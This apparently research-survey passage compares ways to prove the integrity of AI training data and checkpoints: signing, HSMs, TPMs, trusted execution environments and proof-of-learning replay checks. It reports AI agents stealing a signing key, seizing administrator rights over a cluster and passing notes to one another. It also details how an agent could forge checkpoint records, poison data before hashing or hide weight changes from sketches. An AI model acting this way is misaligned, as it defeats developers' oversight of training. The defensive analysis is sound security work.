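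Datasets needed a different method because training software usually shuffles the examples. Sentry hashes each example and adds the digests so that the total is the same in any order. It keeps a running total for each data supplier and compares it with the value the supplier signed. In tests with small batches, authentication took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare an image dataset, and 5% for a text dataset. On an ordinary processor, it took 41% and 76%, respectively.

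Sentry can detect a changed dataset only after the model has trained on it, because the total is complete only after the last batch. The developer could discard the run, but that might waste weeks of work if the run was long. Sentry also copies the private signing key into GPU memory when it signs a model. Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the signing is secure, which is reasonable when the threat is a compromised website. But GPU memory is a poor place for the key if the threat is a model that can run code on the same machine. Sentry supports only NVIDIA's GPUs, and the largest model tested had about a twentieth as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3.

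*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) begins with an attack on a model that identifies vehicle types from sound. The dataset contains about 9,600 recordings of traffic in Melbourne. Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car". The resulting model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect the attack because trucks are rare. If a class makes up a fraction β of the test set, misclassifying every member of it can lower accuracy by at most β, which here is about 2.7 percentage points. If the original model had recognised most of the trucks, accuracy should have fallen by nearly that much, but the reported accuracy did not fall at all. The original may never have been good at recognising trucks, since a model that always answered "car" would score about 84%. Even so, an attack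 on a rare class can lower overall accuracy only slightly.

Dahme's defence requires each stage to sign its output before the next stage reads it. Each leaf of a Merkle tree covers an example's identifier, label and file digests, and the training program stops if the root doesn't match the signed one. Dahme chose ML-DSA-65, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, because training records may need to stay trustworthy for a decade or more. The paper gives no figures for the defence's overhead.

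The defence would catch anyone who flips labels after the root is signed. But Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a compromised annotation company, which could flip the labels before signing them. Checking accuracy separately for each type of vehicle requires no cryptography and would probably expose the 48 changed labels in either case, provided the test labels were correct.

### Adoption, official guidance and law

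NVIDIA is the clearest adopter of OMS. According to CoSAI, every NVIDIA model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has carried an OMS signature. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write OMS and so has an interest in its success, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. Signing is more established for ordinary software. PyPI and npm, the main public sources of Python and JavaScript packages, support Sigstore signatures, which helps protect the libraries that training code depends on.

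These examples concern files that developers release. It is much harder to find out whether frontier developers sign the checkpoints and datasets inside their own training runs. Employees of Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA led or edited CoSAI's paper, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs the coalition's technical steering committee, but the paper doesn't say whether those companies sign their internal artifacts. They could sign them without announcing it, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

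Governments have recommended signing training data. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to sign original datasets, to have the person who makes each later revision sign it, and to use quantum-resistant signatures. The advice is voluntary, and it is awkward to apply when an AI agent makes the revision under an engineer's account.

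The European Union's AI Act is binding but less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to have appropriate cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and pre-trained components. It doesn't require signatures, but they are one way to help meet this requirement. The article also refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which fits a hacker better than a model with legitimate write access.

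These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties do not require a developer to sign the checkpoints of an internal training run.

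### Who controls the key

The main objection to signing every artifact is that a signature is only as trustworthy as the protection of its key. If the signing key that OpenAI's agents stole in July had also been used for checkpoints, the agents could have put a valid signature on an altered checkpoint.

CoSAI accepts that long-lived keys can leak, and cites the hack of the software company SolarWinds as an example. Proponents of signing want to have fewer keys worth stealing. With keyless signing, a private key stolen an hour after signing is useless because its certificate has expired.

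In exchange, users have to trust the certificate authority, as PyPI's *security model* acknowledges. Sigstore reduces the trust needed by requiring the authority to log every certificate and telling users to reject any that is missing from the log. As with website certificates, the owner of an identity can then watch for entries they did not request. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a monitor that automates this.

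Keyless signing protects well against the theft of a key, but less well against an agent that can act as the signer. Whoever controls the job's identity token can obtain a valid certificate, and an agent that runs code inside the training job may be able to request one without breaking in. An agent that controls the identity provider could do the same for every job. Sigstore's *Threat Model* covers both a compromised account and a compromised provider, and calls monitoring critical.

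Monitoring works best when misuse looks unusual. If a training job normally signs one checkpoint an hour, a second signature in the same hour should raise an alarm. But an agent that alters the weights just before the scheduled signature would leave a log that looks normal.

The Update Framework, which Sigstore uses to distribute its own root keys, is designed for the possible compromise of every online server and key, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*. It usually requires developers to manage their own keys, the burden keyless signing was meant to remove. An offline key would be much harder for an agent to steal, but a person would have to approve each use, and a busy engineer might approve an altered checkpoint as readily as a sound one.

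## The case for keeping keys in isolated hardware

Isolated hardware is a middle option between storing a key offline and storing it on an ordinary server. The key can sign automatically, but no program can copy it.

The argument for isolated hardware starts from the fact that an agent that controls a machine can falsify the machine's reports about itself. Suppose a training machine computes a digest of the code it is running and signs the result with a key stored in a file. An agent with administrator rights can read the file and use the key to sign anything. It could also leave the key alone and change the program that computes the digest, so that a false report with the digest of the approved code always gets a genuine signature. A second program that checks the first wouldn't help, because the agent could change that one too.

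The signing key therefore has to be stored where software on the training machine can't reach it. So does the measurement of that software, which is a digest of a program taken before it runs.

### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate device, usually a card or a box on the network, that does nothing but cryptography. It works like this:

1. An administrator tells the device to create a pair of keys. The device generates the private key from its own source of randomness, marks it as non-exportable and returns only the public key.
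2. A program that wants a signature logs in to the device and sends it a digest.
3. The device computes the signature internally and returns it.

If a signing key is kept in a hardware security module (HSM), an intruder who takes over the program that uses the key can request signatures but can't copy the key, so the forgeries stop once the owner shuts the intruder out. If OpenAI's package server had kept its signing key in an HSM, agents could not have copied it on July 13. But an HSM would not have stopped the June 26 attack, in which the server itself issued the token.

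An HSM signs any digest that an authorised program sends. It cannot distinguish an unaltered checkpoint from an altered one, so something else has to decide which requests to sign. A sensible decision depends on knowing what software made the request.

### Trusted platform modules

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip, found in most servers, that keeps a record of the software a machine has started. The record sits in registers that software can't write to directly. Software can only extend a register, which means sending the chip a measurement to combine with what is already there:

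new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Each piece of software measures the next one before starting it.

| Event | Register afterwards |
|---|---|
| The machine powers on | r₀ = 0 |
| Firmware measures the boot loader, m₁ | r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ m₁) |
| The boot loader measures the operating system, m₂ | r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂) |
| The operating system measures the training program, m₃ | r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ m₃) |

Suppose an agent installs an altered operating system. The boot loader measures it before starting it, so the register becomes r₂′ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂′). Once it is running, the altered system can send the chip any measurements it likes, but it can only add to the chain. To hide the change, it would need some x for which H(r₂′ ‖ x) equals r₃, and that would be a hash collision. Restarting the machine resets the register, but then the boot loader measures the altered system again. (Nothing measures the very first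 piece of firmware, so the manufacturer has to make it hard to replace.)

A remote checker can ask the TPM for a signed report of its registers, called a quote:

1. The checker sends a fresh random number.
2. The TPM signs a digest of its registers together with that number, using a key that stays inside the chip.
3. The machine sends the quote, along with a list of the individual measurements.
4. The checker recomputes the chain from the list, confirms that it ends at the signed value, and compares each measurement with those of approved software.

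The random number prevents the machine from replaying an earlier quote. The list can come from an untrusted machine because a false list would not produce the signed value.

An important weakness of a TPM is that it records a program only as it was at startup. If an agent gains administrator rights an hour later and edits the program's memory, including any weights stored there, the TPM's registers don't change.

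### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent that kind of edit by isolating a running program even from the machine's operating system and administrators. Cloud companies sell TEEs as "confidential computing" to customers who don't want the cloud's own staff to read their data. An AI developer worried about its own agents can use TEEs in the same way, treating an agent with administrator rights like the untrusted staff.

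*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a current training server. Intel's TDX, a feature of its server processors, runs a whole virtual machine in encrypted memory. The host's operating system never has the encryption keys, and the hardware detects any attempt to corrupt the memory or replace it with an old copy. At launch, the processor signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, and the signature traces back to a key that Intel certifies.

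Protecting only the CPU leaves out the GPUs, where nearly all the work of training happens. NVIDIA's newer GPUs extend the protection to the GPU itself. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each one contains a private signing key that the factory fuses into the chip and that no software or firmware can read. Before a job starts, a checking service compares signed reports from the CPU and the GPU with reference values. The owner sends in secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model, only after this check passes. NVIDIA says the check typically happens once, at startup.

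The weights are stored unencrypted in the GPU's memory, which is inside the chip's package. All data sent between the CPU and a GPU is encrypted. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, leaves the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted and instead isolates the GPUs as a group. NVIDIA made this mode generally available for eight-GPU Hopper systems with CUDA 12.8. The later Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink.

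If a remote checker knows that a program signs a statement only after finishing a certain computation, then a valid attestation of that program, with the statement inside it, is strong evidence that the computation took place. With a working trusted execution environment (TEE), an agent with the kind of administrator rights that OpenAI's agents gained in July could stop a training job or delete its files, but could not rewrite the weights in the job's memory.

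This depends on the TEE having no exploitable flaw, which a later section covers. It also depends on the code inside being trustworthy. A TEE protects the program from outsiders, but it doesn't help if the program was already flawed or malicious when it was loaded, for instance because a coding agent wrote it that way.

### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, is one of the more complete designs that combine TEEs with signed records. It covers models that pass through several organisations, from data preparation to training, evaluation and deployment. The threat model includes untrusted compute providers, sites that distribute models, and producers of datasets and models. The attacker's goal is to get a legitimate signature on a tampered artifact.

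Each computing provider runs an Atlas client beside its pipeline. The client hashes every artifact that enters or leaves, and the pipeline's code runs in a TEE. When a step finishes, the client writes a record of the inputs, outputs and software, and signs it with a key generated in the TEE. The record also includes the hash of each input's record. An auditor can therefore follow these hashes from the final model back to the original data, and a missing or reordered step breaks the chain.

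A transparency log stores the records, along with the digests of artifacts and software known to be good, which Spoczynski and colleagues call golden values. Before a step reads an artifact, a verification service checks that the right party signed the artifact's record and that its digest matches the golden value. The service then checks the hardware attestation for the step that produced the artifact, and finally traces the artifact's lineage as far back as the user's policy requires.

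Spoczynski and colleagues tried their prototype on two fine-tuning jobs. One ran from adapting a version of BERT, an early language model, to deploying it. The other fine-tuned a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, on Intel Xeon processors. Each of the reranker's training examples contained a query, a relevant text and an irrelevant one. The prototype recorded versions of the reranker built on two base models of about two billion parameters.

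Training took less than 8% longer in every case. In the BERT job, most of the extra time went into generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel processing cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary and give no breakdown, so the 8% is better read as a sign that the design is workable than as a measurement of the slowdown. They also assessed the design's security by reasoning about it, without attacking the prototype.

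Atlas does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. It assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, that every organisation manages its keys well, and that the verifiers and whoever runs the transparency log can be trusted.

An AI company that suspects its own agents would have the most reason to worry about the log. If an agent could edit the golden values, its altered dataset would become the approved one, and Atlas would reject the original. Independent witnesses wouldn't help, since they confirm only that everyone sees the same log. The prototype also runs its verification service inside the client, beside the pipeline it checks. Spoczynski and colleagues did this for convenience, and a real deployment could run the service elsewhere.

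The prototype doesn't attest GPUs, and it leaves training across several machines to future work. Large models need both.

### Laminator and AICert

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs both the training and the recording inside a TEE. It uses Intel's SGX, an older feature that isolates part of a single program in an enclave. The enclave hashes the dataset, the model's architecture and the training settings as it loads each file into protected memory. The model therefore trains on exactly the bytes that the enclave hashed, and an agent can't swap a file between the check and its use. When training ends, the enclave hashes the finished model, and the processor signs a quote that covers all these hashes and the enclave's own code.

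The recording adds almost no time to training. It added 0.32% to the smallest job, which took 11 seconds to train a model that predicts income from census data, and an eighth of a second to the longest, a classifier of film reviews that trained for about 59 hours. These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, because Duddu and colleagues compared their system with training already inside one. They trained on ordinary processors, and their largest model had fewer than 15 million parameters.

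Laminator can attest evaluation scores in the same way, by signing digests of the model and test set together with the accuracy. A developer that picks checkpoints by their scores, as the Olmo 3 team did, could use the signature to catch an agent that later edits a score.

Getting an attestation quote from the processor took roughly 25 to 30 milliseconds, which matters only when a job needs many quotes. The simplest model took 0.75 milliseconds to load and make one prediction, and attestation added almost 30. Duddu and colleagues cut the extra time to 0.88 milliseconds per prediction by having the enclave create its own signing key when it starts, get a single quote that covers the public key, and sign everything afterwards with the private key. A training job that saves many checkpoints could sign them the same way.

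In July 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a demonstration called AICert with the startup Mithril Security. Aguirre and Millet (2024) argue in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that two runs with the same code and data can produce different weights, so an auditor can't check a developer's account by training the model again and needs evidence from the original run.

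AICert gathers that evidence with a TPM. As the machine boots, the TPM records measurements of the firmware, the boot loader and important system files. It then measures the fine-tuning procedure, the data and the final weights, and issues a certificate that ties the weights to everything else it measured. Anyone who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the certificate. The method works with ordinary GPUs, which was a practical advantage in 2024.

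Aguirre and Millet overstate the resulting proof when they call it irrefutable. AICert uses a virtual TPM on Microsoft's Azure, so its users depend on Microsoft to run the TPM honestly. A TPM also doesn't isolate the job, so an agent that gained administrator rights after startup could alter the weights in memory before the final hash. Matching digests show only which data went in, so they don't support Aguirre and Millet's claim that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. Aguirre and Millet acknowledge elsewhere that AICert can't detect poisoned data, that nobody outside the project has audited it, and that it covers only fine-tuning on public data.

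### A signing service at step 1,000

Neither Laminator nor AICert determines whether a checkpoint should be signed. A developer could use a signing service on a separate machine to make that decision, with the service's key stored in an HSM.

In the product-review classifier example, training runs in a TEE and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. An agent has administrator rights on the training machine and its storage, but no access to the signing machine.

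Before the run, two engineers approve a policy and store it on the signing machine. The policy lists the Merkle root of the dataset (R), the digest of the training code (K) and the measurement of the approved environment (E). When the training program starts, it creates a key pair inside the TEE and obtains a hardware attestation that covers E, the public key and a fresh random number from the signing service. The service checks the attestation and stores the public key.

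At step 1,000 the program hashes the weights while they are still in protected memory, which gives the digest c₁₀₀₀. It signs a statement with its TEE key and sends it to the service:

(step 1,000, c₁₀₀₀, c₉₀₀, R, K, E)

| Part of the statement | The service signs only if |
|---|---|
| Step | It is 100 more than in the last statement the service signed |
| Parent checkpoint | It is c₉₀₀, the last checkpoint digest the service signed |
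| Dataset root | It matches R in the policy |
| Code digest | It matches K in the policy |
| Environment | The TEE key that signed the statement belongs to an attested environment with measurement E |

If everything matches, the HSM signs the statement. The service accepts the digest c₁₀₀₀ because the approved program reported it from the approved environment. It can't check whether the digest is correct, because it has no way to determine what weights a thousand steps of training should produce.

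Now suppose that the agent replaces the stored checkpoint with weights of its own, W′. The next job hashes the file before loading it and finds that H(W′) differs from c₁₀₀₀, so it rejects the file. The agent could try to get a signature for W′, but it would have trouble:

- It can't sign a statement as the training program, because that key is in protected memory.
- It could run its own program in a genuine TEE, but the attestation would show a measurement other than E.
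- It could run the approved program with W′ as the starting point. The statement would then name H(W′) as the parent, and the service has never signed that digest.

The agent might also restore the checkpoint from step 900, which also has a valid signature. To catch this, the next job has to query the service to find out which checkpoint it signed last. The job also has to run these checks inside an attested program, or the agent could delete them.

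The same system fails completely if the agent alters the reviews before anyone has hashed them. Suppose it changes the label of "The update deleted my files" from negative to positive. The data pipeline computes a root, R′, from the altered batch. The engineers have never seen another root, so they approve R′. The training program uses R′ to confirm that each review belongs to the set, then trains on it. At step 1,000, every field in the statement is true, and the service signs it.

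If the agent had made the same change after the engineers approved R, the altered review would have failed its Merkle proof and the program would have stopped. The system can therefore catch only changes made after the data is first hashed. A developer can hash the data earlier, for instance by having annotators sign each label on their own devices.

The policy fits reinforcement learning less well because the model writes its answers during the run, so nobody can approve their root in advance. The policy could specify the tasks and the grader instead, and the training program could add each answer and score to a running digest. But models in training often run code to complete their tasks. If that code ran in the same TEE as the training program, the hardware would not separate the two, so the developer would have to run the model's code on another machine.

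Real training runs are also messier than this example. The Olmo 3 developers restarted jobs from earlier checkpoints and merged the weights of parallel runs, and the policy above would block both. Aguirre and Millet mention that developers make unplanned changes to get a working product, and each change to the code would produce a new K that someone would have to approve. A developer could let people grant exceptions, but this would carry the same risk of careless approval as an offline key.

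### The cost of confidential training

Early estimates suggested that training in GPU TEEs would be impractical. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the common method in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs must then combine their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight.

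The GPUs combine their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, one round of combining takes 2(n − 1) steps, and in each step a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. If the software splits the gradients into k rounds, each GPU performs 4k(n − 1) cryptographic operations per training step. GPT-2-XL, which Sentry also used, needed 142 rounds, so with four GPUs each GPU performed 1,704 operations per training step.

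Across six models, training on four GPUs took an average of 8.68 times as long with encryption as without it, and GPT-2-XL took 41.6 times as long. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger pieces cut the GPT-2-XL figure to about three. NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers for this kind of training, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption with their own software. They also could fit only one example per GPU with GPT-2-XL, so the GPUs did very little useful work relative to the amount of encryption.

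Measurements made on real hardware in June 2026 are far lower. Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with confidential mode on and off on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), Verma and Drean tested fine-tuning on eight-GPU H200 and B300 machines. Some of their jobs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The table gives the share of training speed lost, which for Asad and Grunseid's jobs is calculated from the time per step.

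| Measured by | GPUs | Job | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | The same model, 8-bit numbers | 19% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 21% |
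| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% |

Both teams work for companies that sell confidential computing, so they have a reason to prefer low overhead figures. Verma and Drean also ran each job only once in each mode. Still, both sets of results follow the same pattern. Arithmetic on the GPU takes almost no extra time, and the delay comes from communication, so jobs that do less arithmetic per step slow down more.

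Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown in training to encrypted traffic between GPUs and say the hardware makes it unavoidable. But Verma and Drean found that small exchanges between GPUs took 9 to 13 microseconds longer on the H200, which doesn't encrypt that traffic, and 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell, which does. They suspect a fixed setup delay in NVIDIA's firmware. Encryption therefore seems unlikely to be the full explanation, and better firmware might reduce the slowdown.

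Encrypted cables mainly protect against someone who can attach a probe to the machine, and an AI agent would need a human accomplice to do that. A developer that trains on its own premises might therefore accept the H200's unencrypted links, but on these figures it would save little by choosing them.

Confidential mode also makes it harder for engineers to find out why a job is slow. It disables the GPU's profiling and fine-grained timing tools because they could leak protected data.

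These tests used at most eight GPUs, while the largest models train on thousands spread over many machines. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode stops a GPU from exchanging data directly with the network card, as it normally can. The data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU and doesn't get faster with more CPU threads. They expect a new standard called TDISP to allow direct exchange again once GPUs, network cards and drivers all support it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to unencrypted models on Rubin, the company's newest generation, but this is a vendor's claim.

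If a large run lost only 10 to 20% of its speed, the 47 days that Olmo 3's largest base model took would become 52 to 59. A developer that has seen agents take over one of its clusters may accept that delay. The detour between machines would probably make the loss larger, but these measurements can't be used to estimate by how much.

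## The case for checking the training computation itself

The signing service in the product-review example had to accept the digest of step 1,000 on trust because it couldn't compute what the weights should have been. But training is a calculation, so anyone with the starting weights, the data and the code can repeat part of it and compare the results.

A signed record from an untrusted trainer shows only who made a claim, and a hardware attestation is reliable only if the chip's isolation holds. Suppose an agent has stolen the signing keys, exploited a flaw in the trusted execution environment (TEE) and forged convincing records for weights that the approved data and code would never have produced. A verifier who repeats the training steps on another machine will get different weights. To avoid discovery, the agent would have to corrupt the verifier's machine too.

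Repeating a whole run costs about as much as the run did, so since 2021 researchers have looked for cheaper checks.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a trainer keep enough of a run's history for someone else to repeat any part of it. A company could use such a record to prove that it had trained a model that someone else claimed to own, or to check the work of outside machines it didn't trust. The second use is closer to the problem here, which is checking a training job that an agent may have interfered with.

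Each training step computes a gradient g from a batch of examples and moves the weights W a little way against it:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · gᵢ₋₁

The learning rate η scales each update to the weights. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with a list of the examples in each batch, a digest of those examples, and settings such as η. It encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and time-stamps it.

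The verifier first checks the run's starting weights. Random weights must pass a statistical test, and weights from an earlier model must come with their own proof. The verifier then loads a saved checkpoint, trains for k steps on the recorded batches and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next saved checkpoint. The interval passes if this distance is within a tolerance, δ.

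To save work, the verifier replays only the few largest changes in each pass through the dataset. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training moves in small steps, while a forger would probably need a large jump somewhere.

Storage is the main burden on the trainer. One checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model, the size of the largest Olmo 3, takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving one every 100 steps of a 100,000-step run would take 64 terabytes, not counting the optimizer's state. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists scaling the method to the largest models as an unsolved problem.

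### Why honest replays disagree

The tolerance δ is necessary because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can't hold 16,777,217, so a computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 gets 16,777,216 again. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding the 2 gives 16,777,218.

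A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines them can vary with the chip, the software library and the timing. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result, which feeds into the next step and may grow. This is why Aguirre and Millet thought an auditor couldn't check a run by training the model again. Restarting from each saved checkpoint helps, because the differences can grow for only the k steps until the next checkpoint.

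Developers can also force the additions into a fixed order. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs. The overhead is much higher when several GPUs share each matrix multiplication, as they often do for large models, because the available settings for making results exactly repeatable reduce the bandwidth between GPUs by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom software could avoid most of this loss, but nobody has shown that it can.

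### Forging a training history

A forger can exploit this tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021) showed how someone with only the final weights and the dataset could fabricate a training history for those weights. The forger chooses some starting weights, draws a straight line from them to the final weights, and places fake checkpoints along the line at intervals much smaller than δ. The forger then alters training examples until they produce almost no gradient. When a verifier replays any interval, the weights barely move from the first fake checkpoint, so they end up within δ of the next one and the interval passes.

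Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included most of the method's inventors, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack worked only against a careless verifier. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had set k to 100 and allowed the replayed weights to differ by 10%. When Fang and colleagues reduced k to 10 and the allowed difference to 1%, the attack stopped working.

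They then found attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. One exploits the rule for choosing which updates to replay. The forger includes a few large, honest updates, and the verifier uses all its replays on those and never checks the false updates around them. In another, the forger alters the data or settings so that the verifier's replay ends just within the tolerance.

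If intervals are chosen at random after the trainer has committed to the record, a forger can't control which ones are checked. The tolerance is harder to fix. Fang and colleagues tried scaling it to the size of each update, which also limits how far the replayed update can point in a different direction. This stopped every attack known at the time, but they couldn't prove it would stop others. They concluded that a provable guarantee would need a better understanding of how deep learning works.

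These forgers wanted credit for training they hadn't done. A model that tampers with its successor would instead be altering the result of training the developer has paid for. If the check allows an error of δ in each interval, changes just below δ in each of N intervals could in principle move the weights by nearly Nδ in total. Later training might undo some of that, but a tolerance strict enough to catch forgers may still be too loose to catch this kind of tampering.

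### A tighter tolerance

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance by measurement. It is designed for a company that pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. Before the job starts, the company runs the same procedure on several kinds of GPU and records how much the honest gradients differ. The company records these differences at each percentile because an average could hide a large deviation in a few weights. It compares gradients rather than weights because clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights.

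The provider saves a checkpoint at the end of each interval and publishes Merkle commitments to the whole record on a blockchain. A random draw selects the intervals to audit only after the provider has published the commitments. A committee replays the selected intervals and rejects any whose gradients fall outside the measured boundary.

No attack succeeded in the tests, which covered language, vision and image-generation models. In the hardest attack, the attacker knew the boundary and stayed inside it while trying to change particular predictions. The same attack did defeat proof-of-learning in at least one setting. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage for a Qwen3 language model by a factor of 1,996, and the whole system added 14.3% computational overhead.

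That is good evidence that a carefully measured tolerance can be tight enough to matter, but it has gaps. Su and colleagues leave out attacks on the optimizer's state, which an agent with write access to checkpoints could also edit. They also assume that a provider will behave because it loses a deposit if caught, but an AI agent would have no deposit to lose.

False alarms could also be a problem, because an engineer who has dismissed several may dismiss a real one. With a fixed training setup, fewer than 0.5% of checks of honest training failed. If that rate applies to each interval, an audit of 100 intervals could have up to a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

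### Looking for the data in the weights

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method that needs less computation. Language models temporarily overfit to text they have just seen, so a checkpoint predicts the latest batches unusually well. The trainer hands over its checkpoints and its data in the order of use, and the verifier runs the checkpoints on the data to look for this pattern. The verifier doesn't need to replay the training exactly, and tiny rounding differences don't matter.

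The method detects missing data better than extra data. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show all the expected traces of its declared data and still have trained on undeclared poison. In their tests, the method could not reliably detect additions. This is a serious weakness because a poisoner usually wants to add data.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, released in September 2026, is the most complete attempt so far to combine these ideas. They built it because machine-learning researchers publish more claims than anyone has the resources to reproduce. They assume the trainer may be dishonest and controls the training script, the data pipeline, memory and storage.

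Their software runs beside the training job and writes a record of every step:

1. Before the step, it records a compressed version of the weights, called a sketch, together with a hash of the optimizer's state and hashes of the batch.
2. After the step, it records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
3. It computes a pseudorandom number from these entries, the previous record and some secret material. The number determines whether to replay the step. In the tests, the software replayed 1% of steps.
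4. For a selected step, it runs the declared training code again on the saved inputs. It compares the sketch, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one. Each signing key works for one record only, and the software derives the next key from a hash of the current one.

The trainer commits to the result of each step before anyone knows whether the software will replay that step, so the trainer can't cheat only on the unchecked steps. It also can't repeat a whole run until the random choices miss the cheating, because the software generates a new random number for each run, the verifier allows only one attempt per number, and an abandoned run counts as a failure. An agent that stole the current key could derive all later keys but not earlier ones.

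The verifier reads the chain from start to finish, checks the signatures, and confirms that each step began with the weights and optimizer state that the previous step produced. It then compares the finished model with the recorded sketch. The verifier does no training, and one ordinary processor core can do its work as the records arrive. The replays run on the trainer's own chips with the same compiled code, which mostly avoids differences between machines.

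The sketch makes it affordable to record the weights at every step. The software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns, which reduces each row of weights to a shorter list of numbers. In the smallest possible case, a row has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the sketch keeps a single number:

0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂

Changing either weight alone changes the sketch. But a tamperer who knows the formula could add 0.4 to w₁ and subtract 0.3 from w₂ without changing the sketch, because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.8 × 0.3. In general, if the sketch keeps l numbers for each row, a hidden change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

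Liu and Sharma argue that hidden changes are widespread enough for spot checks to find, but the guarantee they prove is weak for large models. Suppose a row has 2,000 weights and its sketch has 200 numbers. A hidden change could touch just 201 of the model's two billion weights, and checking one random weight on a replayed step would find it about once in ten million times. Changes to the data are easier to detect because they normally also alter the optimizer's state, and a replay compares all of that state.

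The sketch did better in practice than the proof suggests. Liu and Sharma searched for changes to a 100-million-parameter model that would alter its response to chosen text, keep its ordinary behaviour intact and leave the sketch unchanged. They found none that did all three. This is encouraging, but a larger model would give a tamperer many more weights to work with.

A verifier can also use the record to search the training data. The software stores a short hash of every run of tokens of a fixed length, so the verifier can hash a passage and look for a match to learn whether the model trained on it. If the chain is complete and contains no match, the verifier can conclude that it did not. A developer could use this to check whether the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May ended up in a later model's training text. The search matches only exact wording, so it would miss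 a paraphrase.

A trainer could also hide data inside the training code, so the system seals the code for each step into a self-contained program and measures its size. The verifier also receives the starting weights, but Liu and Sharma don't claim to detect information hidden in those weights beforehand.

The tests covered models from 100 million to two billion parameters. With 1% of steps replayed, the system almost always detected data being added, removed or swapped in the amounts that earlier work had found sufficient for poisoning. Training a two-billion-parameter model on two GPUs with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, Olmo 3's 47 days of training would become about 56, a delay similar to that from confidential computing.

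The weak point is that the program that holds the secrets and signs the records runs on the trainer's own machine. The program is obfuscated, meaning its makers have scrambled its code to make it hard to understand or change. Liu and Sharma simply assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, copy its code or alter it undetected. The program also shares a Python session with the trainer's code, and they describe their protection of that session as best-effort. They assume an attacker has only a user's control over the job, but OpenAI's agents had administrator rights over a cluster in July.

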